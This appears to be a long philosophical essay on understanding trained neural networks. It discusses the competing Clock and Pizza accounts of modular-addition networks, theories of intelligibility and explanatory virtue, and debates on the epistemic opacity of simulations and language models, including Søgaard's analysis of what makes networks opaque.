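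The researchers found that a weighted sum of these five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's error, while removing everything except these five reduced it by 70%.

### What one can foresee without calculating

Someone with the clock picture can see at once that raising one input by 10 and lowering the other by 10 will not change the answer, because the two extra rotations cancel out. But someone who knew only that the network adds correctly could say the same, because this is true of addition itself. A fairer test would ask about something that can't be inferred from correct answers alone.

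For example, Nanda and colleagues' account makes it easy to see that if we keep only one circle, the network should confuse numbers that are close together on that circle. Seeing this takes no calculation, and one multiplication shows which numbers they are. On the circle with frequency 14, eight steps make 112/113 of a turn, which is almost back to the start, so the most likely wrong answers should be off by 8, not by 1. We could not have predicted this from a complete table of the network's answers.

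Nanda and colleagues also used their account to explain the late jump in accuracy. At each stage of training, they measured how well the network did with only its five final frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training data without them. The circular method began to form after about 1,400 passes, long before accuracy on unseen pairs improved. Accuracy improved when training removed the memorised answers, which had become unnecessary. Explaining something new with the account is the sort of use that de Regt's definition of intelligibility describes.

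*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes the layer after attention, with its max(z, 0) units, as still a black box in their account, which did not explain how the layer produces the values that the algorithm requires. So an account can be intelligible enough to yield good predictions without explaining every step.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* and reported that a similar network used a different method. They trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention held constant, so the second could not multiply the two inputs together.

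The network with constant attention also places the numbers on circles, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, 8 and 6 add up to 2, and their midpoint lies at 210 degrees from the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, lies in the opposite direction, at 30 degrees. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by finding the line. The lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name Pizza. This method requires absolute values, which max(z, 0) units can easily compute, whereas the Clock requires multiplication.

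Anyone who pictures the Pizza can also see where it will fail. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on a clock, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. With 59 numbers there are no exact opposites, but some pairs come close. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, accuracy in the constant-attention network fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs and was 32.8% overall. With three circles, overall accuracy was 91.4%, because each circle fails on different pairs. In the network with ordinary attention, accuracy did not depend on the difference, and three circles were enough for 100%.

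De Regt's test works well in these experiments, but passing it shows only that a person grasps a theory, which may be the wrong one for the network. A person who had mastered the Clock could foresee its consequences effortlessly, apply it to a Pizza network and be wrong about the nearly opposite pairs. De Regt covers the theory's fit to the network with his requirement of empirical adequacy (he does not require truth, a controversial position). For networks, empirical adequacy must include fitting the results of interventions, since both of these networks answered every sum correctly before anyone intervened on them.

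### One algorithm or two?

Two years later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, disputed that the two networks use different methods. They downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and studied all the units with the same frequency together rather than singly. In both networks, the values entering these units formed a flat disc, as they would if the network added the two points like arrows. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They found the same pattern in hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

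If they are right, Nanda and colleagues were wrong about the middle of the calculation, where the network combines the two inputs. Most of their account's predictions would still hold, because both methods share the circles, the frequencies and the final scoring, but the predictions about nearly opposite pairs would not.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as one algorithm. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how independent the right answer's score was of the difference between the inputs. They got 0.17 for one network and 0.85 for the other. The newer analysis, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), does not remove this contrast. It compares such networks to programs that search a graph by the same strategy but store their data differently. Predicting which sums a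 damaged network will get wrong requires the details that this comparison leaves out.

More recent work has extended the circular account and found limits to it. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that does addition with pictures of numbers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) examines networks in which each unit settles on a single frequency. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training does not always produce this result, because a unit that learns the task alone need not settle on one frequency. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies. Yet in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, only 34% of the one-layer transformers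 met their strict criterion for circles, as did about 12% or fewer of those with two to four layers.

### What is the theory of one network?

De Regt's criterion requires an intelligible theory, and it is not obvious what that theory would be for the behaviour of a single trained network. The network's own equations describe it exactly and completely, but a researcher who has only these equations cannot work out any of their consequences without running the calculation, so they are not intelligible by De Regt's criterion.

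The Clock has the role of a model in de Regt's scheme, although it looks like a better candidate for the theory. Scientists use a theory to construct a model, an idealised picture of a phenomenon, and the model connects the theory to the phenomenon. The Clock is such a picture of one network, or of a family of them. The theory is whatever the researchers used to construct it, which was mostly trigonometry, the mathematics of waves and general knowledge of how transformers work. Mathematicians had worked out the first two long before anyone trained a network. Researchers who study how a language model writes a persuasive letter have no comparable theory of persuasive letters to start from.

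McCracken and colleagues offer something closer to a theory of the networks themselves. They argue that all the networks they studied narrow down the answer in a way that resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a method for finding a number from its remainders. Each frequency picks out a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four randomly chosen frequencies are enough for modulo 113 to give an even chance that the right answer beats every other by at least a tenth of its own score. For a modulus ten times as large, six are enough. They trained networks with many different moduli and found this pattern of growth. Someone who knows the theory can therefore say roughly what to expect in a network that nobody has examined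 yet.

De Regt counts any collection of principles that guides observation and model-building as a theory, even if nobody has written it down. Kelp thinks De Regt should not require a theory at all, and borrows an example from Peter Lipton. Galileo imagined tying a light weight to a heavy one. If heavy things fell faster, the light weight would slow the heavy one down, but the pair would also have to fall faster than the heavy one alone because together they are heavier. A person who follows this contradiction understands why the speed of a fall cannot depend on weight, without needing a theory of gravity. De Regt could answer that even this argument relies on some principles about falling bodies. But Khalifa has objected that De Regt's notion of a theory is too broad, and this reply would strengthen the objection. If a few loose principles are enough, nearly every explanation of a network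 comes with a theory, so requiring one rules out very little.

### Virtues as standards

Researchers need a way to choose between competing explanations of a network. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions two teams that studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that cannot both be right, although each explanation seemed valid. The paper collects "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, and defines most of them mathematically.

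Simplicity can be measured in three ways. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation posits, conciseness is its length in bits, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that could generate it. The choice of measure can matter in practice. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activations down into a large set of candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. In earlier work that the paper describes, replacing a count of active features with a measure of conciseness gave researchers a principled way to decide how large the set should be.

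Unification measures how far an explanation connects observations, beyond predicting each of them separately. Suppose an explanation implies that two networks will either both use circles or both avoid them, with equal probability. Each network then has a 50% chance of using circles, so treating them as independent would give a 25% chance that both do. The explanation makes this outcome twice as likely, at 50%, and its unification score is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, or one bit.

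Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve the balance between accuracy and complexity. An explanation is fruitful if it succeeds with data that nobody had when it was proposed. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then assess four methods. Grouping similar inputs or activations simplifies a network but does not reveal causes. Sparse autoencoders do better on simplicity, but researchers can keep adding features without a clear reason, so the results may be too easy to vary. Circuit analysis does well on accuracy and causal steps but badly on unification, because researchers tend to explain one circuit at a time and have few general principles about which circuits to expect. They favour compact proofs, which turn an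 explanation into a formal guarantee of the network's minimum accuracy. A better explanation allows a shorter proof of a higher minimum. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

These standards overlap with de Regt's list of qualities, which also includes unification and simplicity. De Regt values such qualities because they help particular scientists use a theory, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi value them as signs of truth. Once the background theory is fixed, an explanation's length in bits is the same for every reader, but its intelligibility still depends on what the reader knows. For example, the formula cos(A + B − C) is very short, but it is intelligible only to someone who knows what a cosine is.

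Ayonrinde and Jaburi mainly recommend that the field look for general laws. They compare a researcher who lists all the features in a model to a biologist who names every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact. The theory of how networks perform modular addition is an example of what they want, but it took several teams years to develop, even though mathematicians already understood the task completely. Researchers still disagree about whether the networks use one algorithm or two.

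## Epistemic opacity

The researchers who spent years on a network that adds could, with enough patience, have checked one of its sums by hand. Nobody can do this for much larger computations, a problem that philosophers first discussed at length in the context of computer simulations. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) uses the example of HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office. The program starts from a state of the atmosphere and ocean, calculates the state half an hour later, and repeats this about seven million times to cover 400 years. No one can follow all the arithmetic, even though scientists chose the equations.

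### Opacity and essential opacity

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. The process is essentially opaque to the person if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of these elements.

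Nearly everything is opaque to nearly everyone in the weaker sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised 2026) gives the example that many people do not know how books are bound but could learn. No amount of study removes essential opacity, and a process that is essentially opaque to one person because of human nature is essentially opaque to everyone. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that both kinds come in degrees, since one person can know more of a process than another, or more this year than last. If a process is essentially opaque to someone, they can reduce its opacity only up to a limit.

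Humphreys holds that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque because they are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand. He argues that automation first made parts of the route from a theory to its results impossible for people to inspect in the 1940s, when scientists began to use electronic computers. He calls the problem of having to understand and evaluate methods that exceed human abilities the "anthropocentric predicament". Philosophers had nearly always studied knowledge as something that people produce and possess, an approach he thinks is no longer adequate in fields where machines are better authorities than people.

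Humphreys also distinguishes a hybrid scenario, in which machines do part of the science and people deal with the results, from an automated scenario, in which machines do all of it and human abilities no longer matter. In the hybrid scenario, a simulation therefore has to suit both the computer and its human users. Humphreys finds the automated scenario more interesting philosophically, but he wrote only about the hybrid one, which he expected to last for the near term.

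### Is the problem new?

Humphreys was replying to Frigg and Reiss, who claim in *The Philosophy of Simulation* that simulations "raise few if any new philosophical problems". They divide the question of whether to trust a simulation into two parts. The first is whether the computer has solved the equations accurately enough, which is a matter for mathematicians. The second is whether the equations describe the world correctly, which philosophers already ask about every scientific model, including those solved with pencil and paper.

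Frigg and Reiss give the example of a pendulum with a hinge in its arm. If we lock the hinge, we can solve the pendulum's equation by hand, but if we let the hinge move, we need a computer. The symbols for the pendulum's position and momentum mean the same in both cases. They argue that if a mathematician found a formula for the pendulum with the moving hinge, no one would have to rethink how the equation relates to the world.

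Humphreys answers that the formula would make a difference, because people could then follow the route from the model to its predictions and the opacity would disappear. He also objects to arguments about what is possible in principle. Frigg and Reiss imagine a future computer that calculates every state instantly, and Humphreys calls this a "philosophical fantasy". Predictions have to arrive before the events they predict, so a weather simulation that took a million years to run would be useless for prediction.

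Frigg and Reiss concede that when a simulation doesn't fit the data, the fault could be in its assumptions or in the method of calculation. If a model that people can solve by hand doesn't fit, and no one has made a slip, its assumptions must be wrong. Even a simulation that fits well is hard to interpret, because errors in the assumptions and the calculation may cancel out. They regard this as a version of an old problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem, about testing several assumptions at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects their division between assumptions and calculation, because scientists sometimes choose equations to cancel out errors in the calculation.

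Most of this dispute is about whether philosophers need new theories for simulations, but opacity could be a serious problem without being a new one. Humphreys's definition is a better guide to how serious the problem is, if we can say which elements of a process are relevant.

### Which elements are relevant?

Humphreys says only that what counts as an epistemically relevant element depends on the kind of process. Beisbart replies that this definition of opacity faces a dilemma, because we can divide the same simulation into large steps or small ones. A large step might be the calculation of the whole climate at a certain date. Such steps are clearly relevant, but there are few of them and scientists can easily know their results, which appear in the output. A small step might be the addition of two numbers. No one can know all of these steps, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant,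 since scientists can also use an instrument without knowing every detail of how it works. Either way, the simulation may not count as opaque.

Beisbart also finds the word "know" unclear. Knowing a step could mean knowing that it takes place, what it is for, which numbers went in and came out, or whether the result is correct.

The same difficulty arises when a language model produces a single token. A model with 7 billion parameters performs about 14 billion operations per token, roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. A model of this size typically has around 32 layers, and if we treat each layer as one element, a researcher can know the inputs and outputs of all 32. If we treat each operation as an element, nobody can know them all, but few of them seem to matter individually. Engineers often round a model's parameters to save memory, which slightly changes nearly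 every multiplication, yet the model usually still chooses the same token.

Humphreys could reply that the relevant elements of a network are its features and circuits, which matter to what the network does and are hard to know even for someone who has every number in the network. This seems to be the best defense of his definition, but it changes what the definition requires. Researchers have to explain part of a network before they can identify a circuit in it, so knowing the relevant elements would already involve some understanding of why the network gives its outputs.

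### Surveyability and the four-colour theorem

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, propose a different repair. They treat a computation as a justification, an argument from premises to a conclusion, and its relevant elements are the steps of the argument. The computation is opaque to someone who lacks access to all the steps and cannot survey them. The computer may discard the steps too quickly for anyone to record them, or a person may have a full record but no time to check it. How much there is to check depends on what the person already knows. Someone who understands a computer's basic circuits can justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", because they can count a familiar circuit as a single step.

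The idea of surveyability comes from a debate about a mathematical proof. In 1852, Francis Guthrie noticed that he could colour a map of England's counties with four colours so that no two counties sharing a border had the same colour, and he wondered whether this was true of every map. Appel and Haken proved in 1976 that it is. They listed more than 1,000 arrangements of regions, at least one of which would have to appear in any smallest map that needed a fifth colour. They then showed that each arrangement is reducible, meaning that it cannot appear in such a map, so no such map exists. A computer had to check that the arrangements were reducible, and Appel and Haken recall that some mathematicians were "rather dismayed".

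The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof is surveyable only if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand, and that Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem is therefore not surveyable. Paul Teller objected that Appel and Haken did survey all the arrangements of map regions in the proof, with a computer's help. Mathematicians have since written a version of the proof in a formal language so that a computer can check every step. This makes an error much less likely, but the formal version still fails Tymoczko's condition because no one can check it by hand.

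About two decades after the proof, Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result was "not yet fully understood". He had no doubt that four colours are enough. So a person can have a proof and still feel that they do not fully understand why the theorem is true.

### One token by hand

A person who did one operation per second without a break would need some 440 years to do the 14 billion operations for one token. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes how human computers divided the work of producing giant mathematical tables during the French Revolution. Each needed to understand only their own step, and a master mathematician could in principle check the whole process. If a thousand people shared the work in this way, one token would still take them just over five months, and an answer of 300 tokens more than 130 years. The production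 of even one token is therefore opaque to any human being by Durán and Formanek's definition.

This result matters less for a language model than for a climate simulation. HadCM3 is supposed to approximate the solutions of equations that scientists chose in advance, and its program might do this badly. A trained network has no such equations to approximate, because its own arithmetic defines it. Someone who spent 440 years checking that arithmetic would learn that the computer had multiplied and added correctly, but not whether the token was a good answer. Hardly anyone doubts that the arithmetic is correct, and a second computer could confirm it in under a second. Durán and Formanek think we can be justified in believing results we cannot survey if the process that produces them is reliable, a view they call computational reliabilism.

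The number of operations also does not determine how hard an outcome is to understand. Suppose a computer adds up all the whole numbers from 1 to 14 billion, one after another. Checking its work would also take about 440 years. But we can pair the smallest number with the largest, the next smallest with the next largest, and so on, to get 7 billion pairs that each add up to 14,000,000,001, so the total is 98,000,000,007,000,000,000. Anyone who follows this argument can see why the total is correct, and that leaving out the number 5 would reduce it by 5.

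### Knowing every step without understanding

Beisbart describes the opposite case, in which Susan, an imaginary super-scientist, knows every relevant calculation in a simulation and has checked them all. She knows that a variable rose above 1 at some step, and that one step earlier it was above 0.8 and two others were above 0.1. But she might not realise that the earlier values are the reason for the later one, or be able to say what would have happened if one calculation had gone wrong. Humphreys quotes a similar example from the physicist Steven Weinberg. If a computer followed every molecule in a glass of water, the result would be a "mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asks how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

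Susan can survey the simulation and still not understand it, so Beisbart concludes that surveyability is too narrow a basis for defining opacity. He proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that it is difficult for average scientists to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. These are scientists who know how the method is set up and have just applied it for the first time.

He thinks the knowledge is fairly easy to get for simulations, but the understanding is not. We can describe a simulation as electrical activity in the hardware, as a series of computations, or as a series of states of the model's climate. No one can know a full explanation in terms of the hardware or the computations. But a scientist can know that a forecast follows from the initial state of the climate and the model's equations, provided there is good evidence that the program solves the equations properly.

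Understanding requires more, and Beisbart draws on Alison Hills's list of abilities to explain what. HadCM3 predicted that the average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Someone who understood why could infer how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, or which changes to the model would lower it to 0.32 metres. Scientists find such inferences extremely difficult.

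Scientists can change a climate model and run it again, but Beisbart argues that this takes too much computing time to count as an easy inference. On one processor, a low-resolution version of HadCM3 took about four hours to simulate a month, so simulating 400 years would take more than two years. He adds that scientists mostly learn the direction of an effect from experience with many runs, such as that rainfall will increase, and not its size.

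Beisbart's point about computing time does not apply to language models, because anyone can change a word in the input and get a new token almost at once. His other point still applies, since a user who has tried a thousand inputs has learned what happens in those cases, and perhaps some rough patterns, but may still be surprised by the next one. Beisbart also asks, without answering, whether the one who understands could be a human and a machine combined. If so, running the model again might be part of that combined system's own reasoning.

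Given the text "The capital of France is", most people can foresee that a language model's next token will be "Paris", and that it will be "Rome" if we replace France with Italy. This requires only some geography and knowing that the model is usually right about such things. It is much harder to say which parameters to adjust so that the model answers "Lyon" without affecting what it says about other countries. Researchers can answer such questions only for some behaviours and after a great deal of work, so one step of a language model is very opaque by Beisbart's definition.

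A model's opacity can decrease over time. The 14 billion operations will take just as long by hand in the future, but the difficulty of understanding a token depends on which concepts and methods scientists have. Beisbart considers scientists who are new to the particular case, so a year of research on one model would not make that model less opaque in his sense, but a method that let any competent researcher get the same results in an afternoon would. The number of operations does not show whether human nature limits such progress.

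### Can good design remove opacity?

Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, denies that large simulations have to be opaque. He blames their opacity on poor software engineering. In a well-designed program, separate modules do separate jobs and exchange information in clearly defined ways, so programmers can understand, test and repair one module at a time, even though they can't trace every possible path through the program. Developers of complex simulations often neglect modular design and rely on "kludges", clumsy pieces of code that work for reasons no one fully understands.

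As evidence that structure matters, Newman cites a study of a large program with many releases. Defects involving more than one component took over 20 times as many changes to correct as defects in a single component, and were six to eight times more likely to persist into the next release.

These figures are good evidence that a badly organised program is harder to repair, but they do not show that a well-organised one is transparent. Durán and Formanek point out that good design also creates some opacity, because modules are designed to hide details from the programmers who use them. A more serious problem for Newman is Beisbart's example of the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules. A competent programmer can write it in a few lines without any kludges, but it is still very difficult to understand why a particular pattern appears after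 many steps.

Language models pose a further difficulty for Newman's proposal. The program that runs a transformer can be short, modular and easy to read, so it may already meet his standards. But two models that use the same program can behave quite differently because they have different parameters, and no engineer arranged those parameters into modules with defined functions.

### Opaque to whom?

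Beisbart measures opacity by what is difficult for an average scientist, but the person who has to act on an output may not be a scientist. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, describes opacity as the inability of "the decision-maker or responsible agent" to survey, in good time, the steps from input to output. He notes that neither users nor engineers of language models can do this in real time, and that they may not always be able to afterwards.

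A reader of Schliesser's essay asked whether cars, refrigerators and MRI scanners are opaque too, since most people don't know how they work. Schliesser replied that this depends on the circumstances, because opacity is relative to the person responsible. Another reader suggested asking whether the relevant experts can find the cause when something fails. They usually can with a refrigerator, so it matters little that its owner doesn't understand it.

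Whether an explanation arrives in good time can also depend on who needs it. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to help with diagnoses, and researchers need six months to explain one of its mistakes. Their explanation comes too late for the doctor who had to treat the patient that afternoon, but it may be in time for the engineer deciding whether to withdraw the model. Explanatory work reduces opacity in Schliesser's sense only if it reaches the person making the decision before they have to decide.

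The philosopher Kenny Easwaran commented that much of the opacity in relying on language models is the same kind found in relying on human experts. Schliesser agreed and called this a feature of his argument. No ruler can be everywhere, so governments have long depended on officials whose work they can't follow in detail, and have managed the risk with specialists, audits and courts. Schliesser thinks language models intensify this old problem rather than create a new kind of problem.

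Other readers doubted the comparison. One pointed out that we have far more experience judging people than AI systems, and that many users expect to rely on a language model without anything like the training or peer review that experts go through. Another argued that a ruler can send an auditor to ask officials why they made a decision, but no auditor can work out how a language model arrived at its output. Schliesser shares this worry, though he does not rule out that such audits will become possible. Air crash investigators learn from flight recorders and wreckage, and he sees no equivalent for language models.

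Investigators can repeat a language model's computation exactly if someone has kept the input, the parameters and any random numbers that the program used. But no one knows what most of the activations in a large language model mean, so a record of them is less useful than a flight recorder's readings of altitude or engine speed, which engineers can interpret.

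## Where the opacity of trained networks comes from

Climate simulations and language models both take more steps than anyone could check by hand, but people wrote the simulation's equations. A programmer decided that a certain variable in the climate model HadCM3 would stand for the air temperature at a certain place, so a scientist who looks it up halfway through a run knows what the number means. Nobody decided what the activations inside a trained network would stand for, because training determined what they respond to.

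*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes how scientists used to choose by hand which quantities to derive from their raw data, a choice that a deep network can now make during training. Humphreys calls the result "representational opacity", meaning that no one can tell how the network represents the thing it makes predictions about.

However, scientists can write a model's equations without fully understanding the model. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) say that simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, are opaque because astrophysicists do not fully understand why the simulations succeed or fail. Doboszewski and Elder worry more about these simulations than about the opacity of the machine learning methods that astronomers build on top of them.

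### Algorithm, code and run

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three forms of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

Climate models lose functional transparency when programmers add kludges, which are patches that can change the algorithm without a theoretical reason. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey discovered that they lacked structural transparency when they calculated the same function with two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their field had not noticed. Run transparency matters for telescopes carried by balloons because cosmic rays can flip bits in their electronics.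 Someone who knew the algorithm and the code perfectly could still miss such an error.

Creel argues that a person can have any one of these forms of transparency without the others. In a small enough network, for example, we can follow every unit's response to an image and so know how the code produces the answer. But we may still not know why the network classifies images correctly or how much each unit contributes, so Creel concludes that we lack functional transparency.

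### How a network changed and what it learned

Boge distinguishes two kinds of opacity in neural networks. How-opacity concerns how training changes a network's function in response to data. What-opacity concerns what the network learned, such as which patterns in the data it relies on. He treats them as separate because researchers can reduce either one without reducing the other.

In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured how much information each hidden layer carried about the input and about the correct output. During training, the layers first gained information about the output and then lost information about the input that they did not need. Later work found that this pattern depends on which activation function the units use. Still, the finding concerned how networks learn, so it hardly mattered that the data were points on a sphere.

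In 2018, Chang and colleagues studied what a network had learned when trained to pick out signs of a hypothetical new particle in particle collisions. They removed the information about one physical quantity at a time and observed how much worse the network did. For one version of the particle, removing mass was enough to make the network useless. For another, the network still had some success until they also removed a quantity related to the directions of the outgoing particles. They found this without following any parameter through training.

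Boge thinks what-opacity is unique to deep learning, because a simulation's algorithm already contains whatever makes its inputs lead to its results. But the outputs of some older learning methods are also hard to explain, so at least part of the problem may not be specific to deep learning.

### Søgaard's test

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, asks which properties of a network are enough to make it opaque. He calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its parameters resulted from its training data. The two kinds of explanation resemble two ways a doctor can justify a diagnosis, by pointing to a patch on an X-ray or by mentioning earlier patients with the same symptoms.

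Søgaard considers five properties that other writers have blamed:

- size, or the number of parameters
- continuity, which means computing with continuous values instead of discrete symbols
- nonlinearity, which comes from functions such as max(z, 0)
- instrumentality, which means having parameters with no assigned meaning
- incrementality, which means training on small random batches of data, one after another

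To test whether a property causes opacity, Søgaard starts with a model that people agree is transparent, adds only that property, and asks whether the model becomes opaque. Removing the property from an opaque network would be a poor test, because the network could stay opaque for other reasons even if the property contributes to its opacity.

One of his starting points is a small decision tree, a set of nested questions. If an object is red, the tree outputs 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box. If it is blue, the outputs are reversed. This is the exclusive-or task again, with "red" and "box" as the inputs.

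His other starting point is a Naive Bayes classifier, which treats each clue as independent evidence. Suppose "good" appears in 40% of positive film reviews and 10% of negative ones, while "dull" appears in 5% and 10%. Finding "good" multiplies the odds that a review is positive by four, and finding "dull" halves them. If the odds start even, they are two to one that a review containing both words is positive.

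| Property added | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality | No | No |
| Incrementality | No | Yes, unless the order of the data is sure to make no difference |

The results for continuity and nonlinearity follow immediately, because Naive Bayes uses continuous probabilities and the decision tree is nonlinear. For instrumentality, Søgaard adds a compound variable to the tree, such as mass, which is volume times density. This example is weak because mass is a familiar concept, whereas a hidden unit may combine its inputs in a way that matches no concept we have. His better example is clustering, which people regard as transparent even though the groups it produces need not correspond to anything in the world.

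Size causes inference-opacity because people can only keep a few things in mind. We can explain why a classifier labeled a short review positive by saying that four positive words outweighed two negative ones, but not if thousands of words matter. Pruning can sometimes remove 19 out of every 20 parameters with little loss of performance, but a network with a million parameters would still have 50,000. Size does not cause training-opacity, however, because each probability in even an enormous Naive Bayes classifier comes from a simple count that anyone can repeat.

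Incrementality causes training-opacity because the result can depend on the order of the data. Suppose a single parameter starts at 0, and each example moves it halfway towards that example's value. If the first example is 0 and the second is 1, the parameter ends at 0.5. If the 1 comes first, the parameter rises to 0.5 and then falls to 0.25. Someone who has the data but not the order cannot explain the parameter's final value. The order does not affect inference-opacity, because an untrained network that happened to have the same parameters would be just as hard to understand.

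### Is size enough?

Søgaard hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque, but admits he has not proved that size is the only source of inference opacity.

Even the claim that size is sufficient for opacity has a problem. Take a network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and one output. Without biases, it has 1,011,000 weights. If its units only compute weighted sums, an expert can multiply the layers together and get an equivalent formula with ten weights, one for each input. Applying max(z, 0) to each hidden unit's sum generally prevents this simplification. So nonlinearity, though harmless in a small tree, can determine whether a network with a million parameters reduces to a much simpler formula. Søgaard could reply that the relevant size is the length of the shortest accurate description, but we cannot find this by counting parameters.

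A large decision tree also differs from a dense network in how much of the model is used for each input. A tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on every path can contain more than a million questions, but it uses only 20 of them for any one input. If a bank used such a tree to assess loans, an applicant could read the 20 answers that led to a refusal. In a dense network, nearly every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so a network with a million parameters may use most of them for every applicant.

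The tree is still inference-opaque by Søgaard's definition, because nobody can say in general why it decides as it does. Creel similarly denies that following one path through a program makes the whole program transparent. But the applicant wanted only the reason for one decision, which the tree provides.

Søgaard notes that networks can generally be rewritten as decision trees, and so doubts that they are any harder to inspect than trees are. But each step in the rewritten tree would test whether some weighted sum of the inputs is above zero, rather than something familiar like whether an object is red. A person could follow the path to its end without finding a reason they recognised. Parameters without meaning are therefore a bigger problem in a large model than in a small one.

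Søgaard anticipates the objection that his five properties might cause opacity together. He replies that online random forests, which combine many decision trees and update them as data arrive, are also large, instrumental and incremental, yet people usually consider them inference-transparent. But if large forests are inference-transparent, size is not sufficient for opacity either. Adding one property at a time would also miss opacity that arises only when two properties are combined.

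*AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, offers a way to test the hypothesis about small models. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit research group behind the collection, spent most of their effort on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They want an explanation that predicts a network's accuracy from its parameters at least as precisely as testing the network on random examples would with the same amount of computing.

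Researchers have worked out how a network with ten parameters compares two numbers. They calculated that it should make about one error in 13,000 cases, very close to the rate they measured. They also more or less understand a network with 32 parameters that handles three numbers.

The next network they studied closely has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. It reads ten numbers one at a time and passes 16 activations from each step to the next. The researchers found approximate descriptions of five of the 16 hidden units, which track quantities such as the largest number so far. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the same approach did not work on them. The researchers also built their own network for the task, with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy, but could not match most of the trained network's units to those in theirs. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*,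 Hilton (August 2026) still called such networks "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

Søgaard could answer that ARC's standard is stricter than his, or that 432 parameters are already too many to keep in mind. But a Naive Bayes classifier with 432 probabilities would be tedious to follow without being opaque, because each probability contributes separately. If "small" just means small enough to understand, the hypothesis cannot be wrong. A more informative conclusion is that a model becomes opaque at a much smaller size when its parameters interact densely and it applies nonlinear functions repeatedly.

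### More than the order of the data

The explanation of training-opacity is also incomplete. Søgaard himself notes that two networks with different random starting parameters respond to different examples even if they see the same data in the same order. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) study the broader problem that we do not understand how a network's parameters develop during training. They trace this problem to three properties of training. First, small differences in the starting parameters can grow, as when a ball on the ridge of a roof rolls down one side or the other. Second, training involves feedback, since each update depends on the parameters produced by earlier ones. Third, training is sensitive to the data.

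Better records would help with some of this opacity, since a developer who saved the starting parameters and the order of the data could repeat the training. But Stein and Raidl stress that even designers with full access to the process may not understand it. They add that some of the opacity may be irreducible, because networks could not learn in the same way without the properties that cause it.

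We also cannot predict from the task alone what a network will learn. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) compared thousands of networks trained on memory and decision-making tasks and found that networks that performed equally well could have very different internal solutions.

### Transparent for what purpose?

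Some philosophers argue that a model's transparency depends less on its computations than on what people want to learn from it. In 1950 the economist Bill Phillips described a hydraulic model of an economy, in which water flowing through tubes represented money. Its users could see which part of the machine stood for which part of the economy. A digital computer can calculate the same flows, but someone who understood every instruction might still not know which ones represented parts of the economy.

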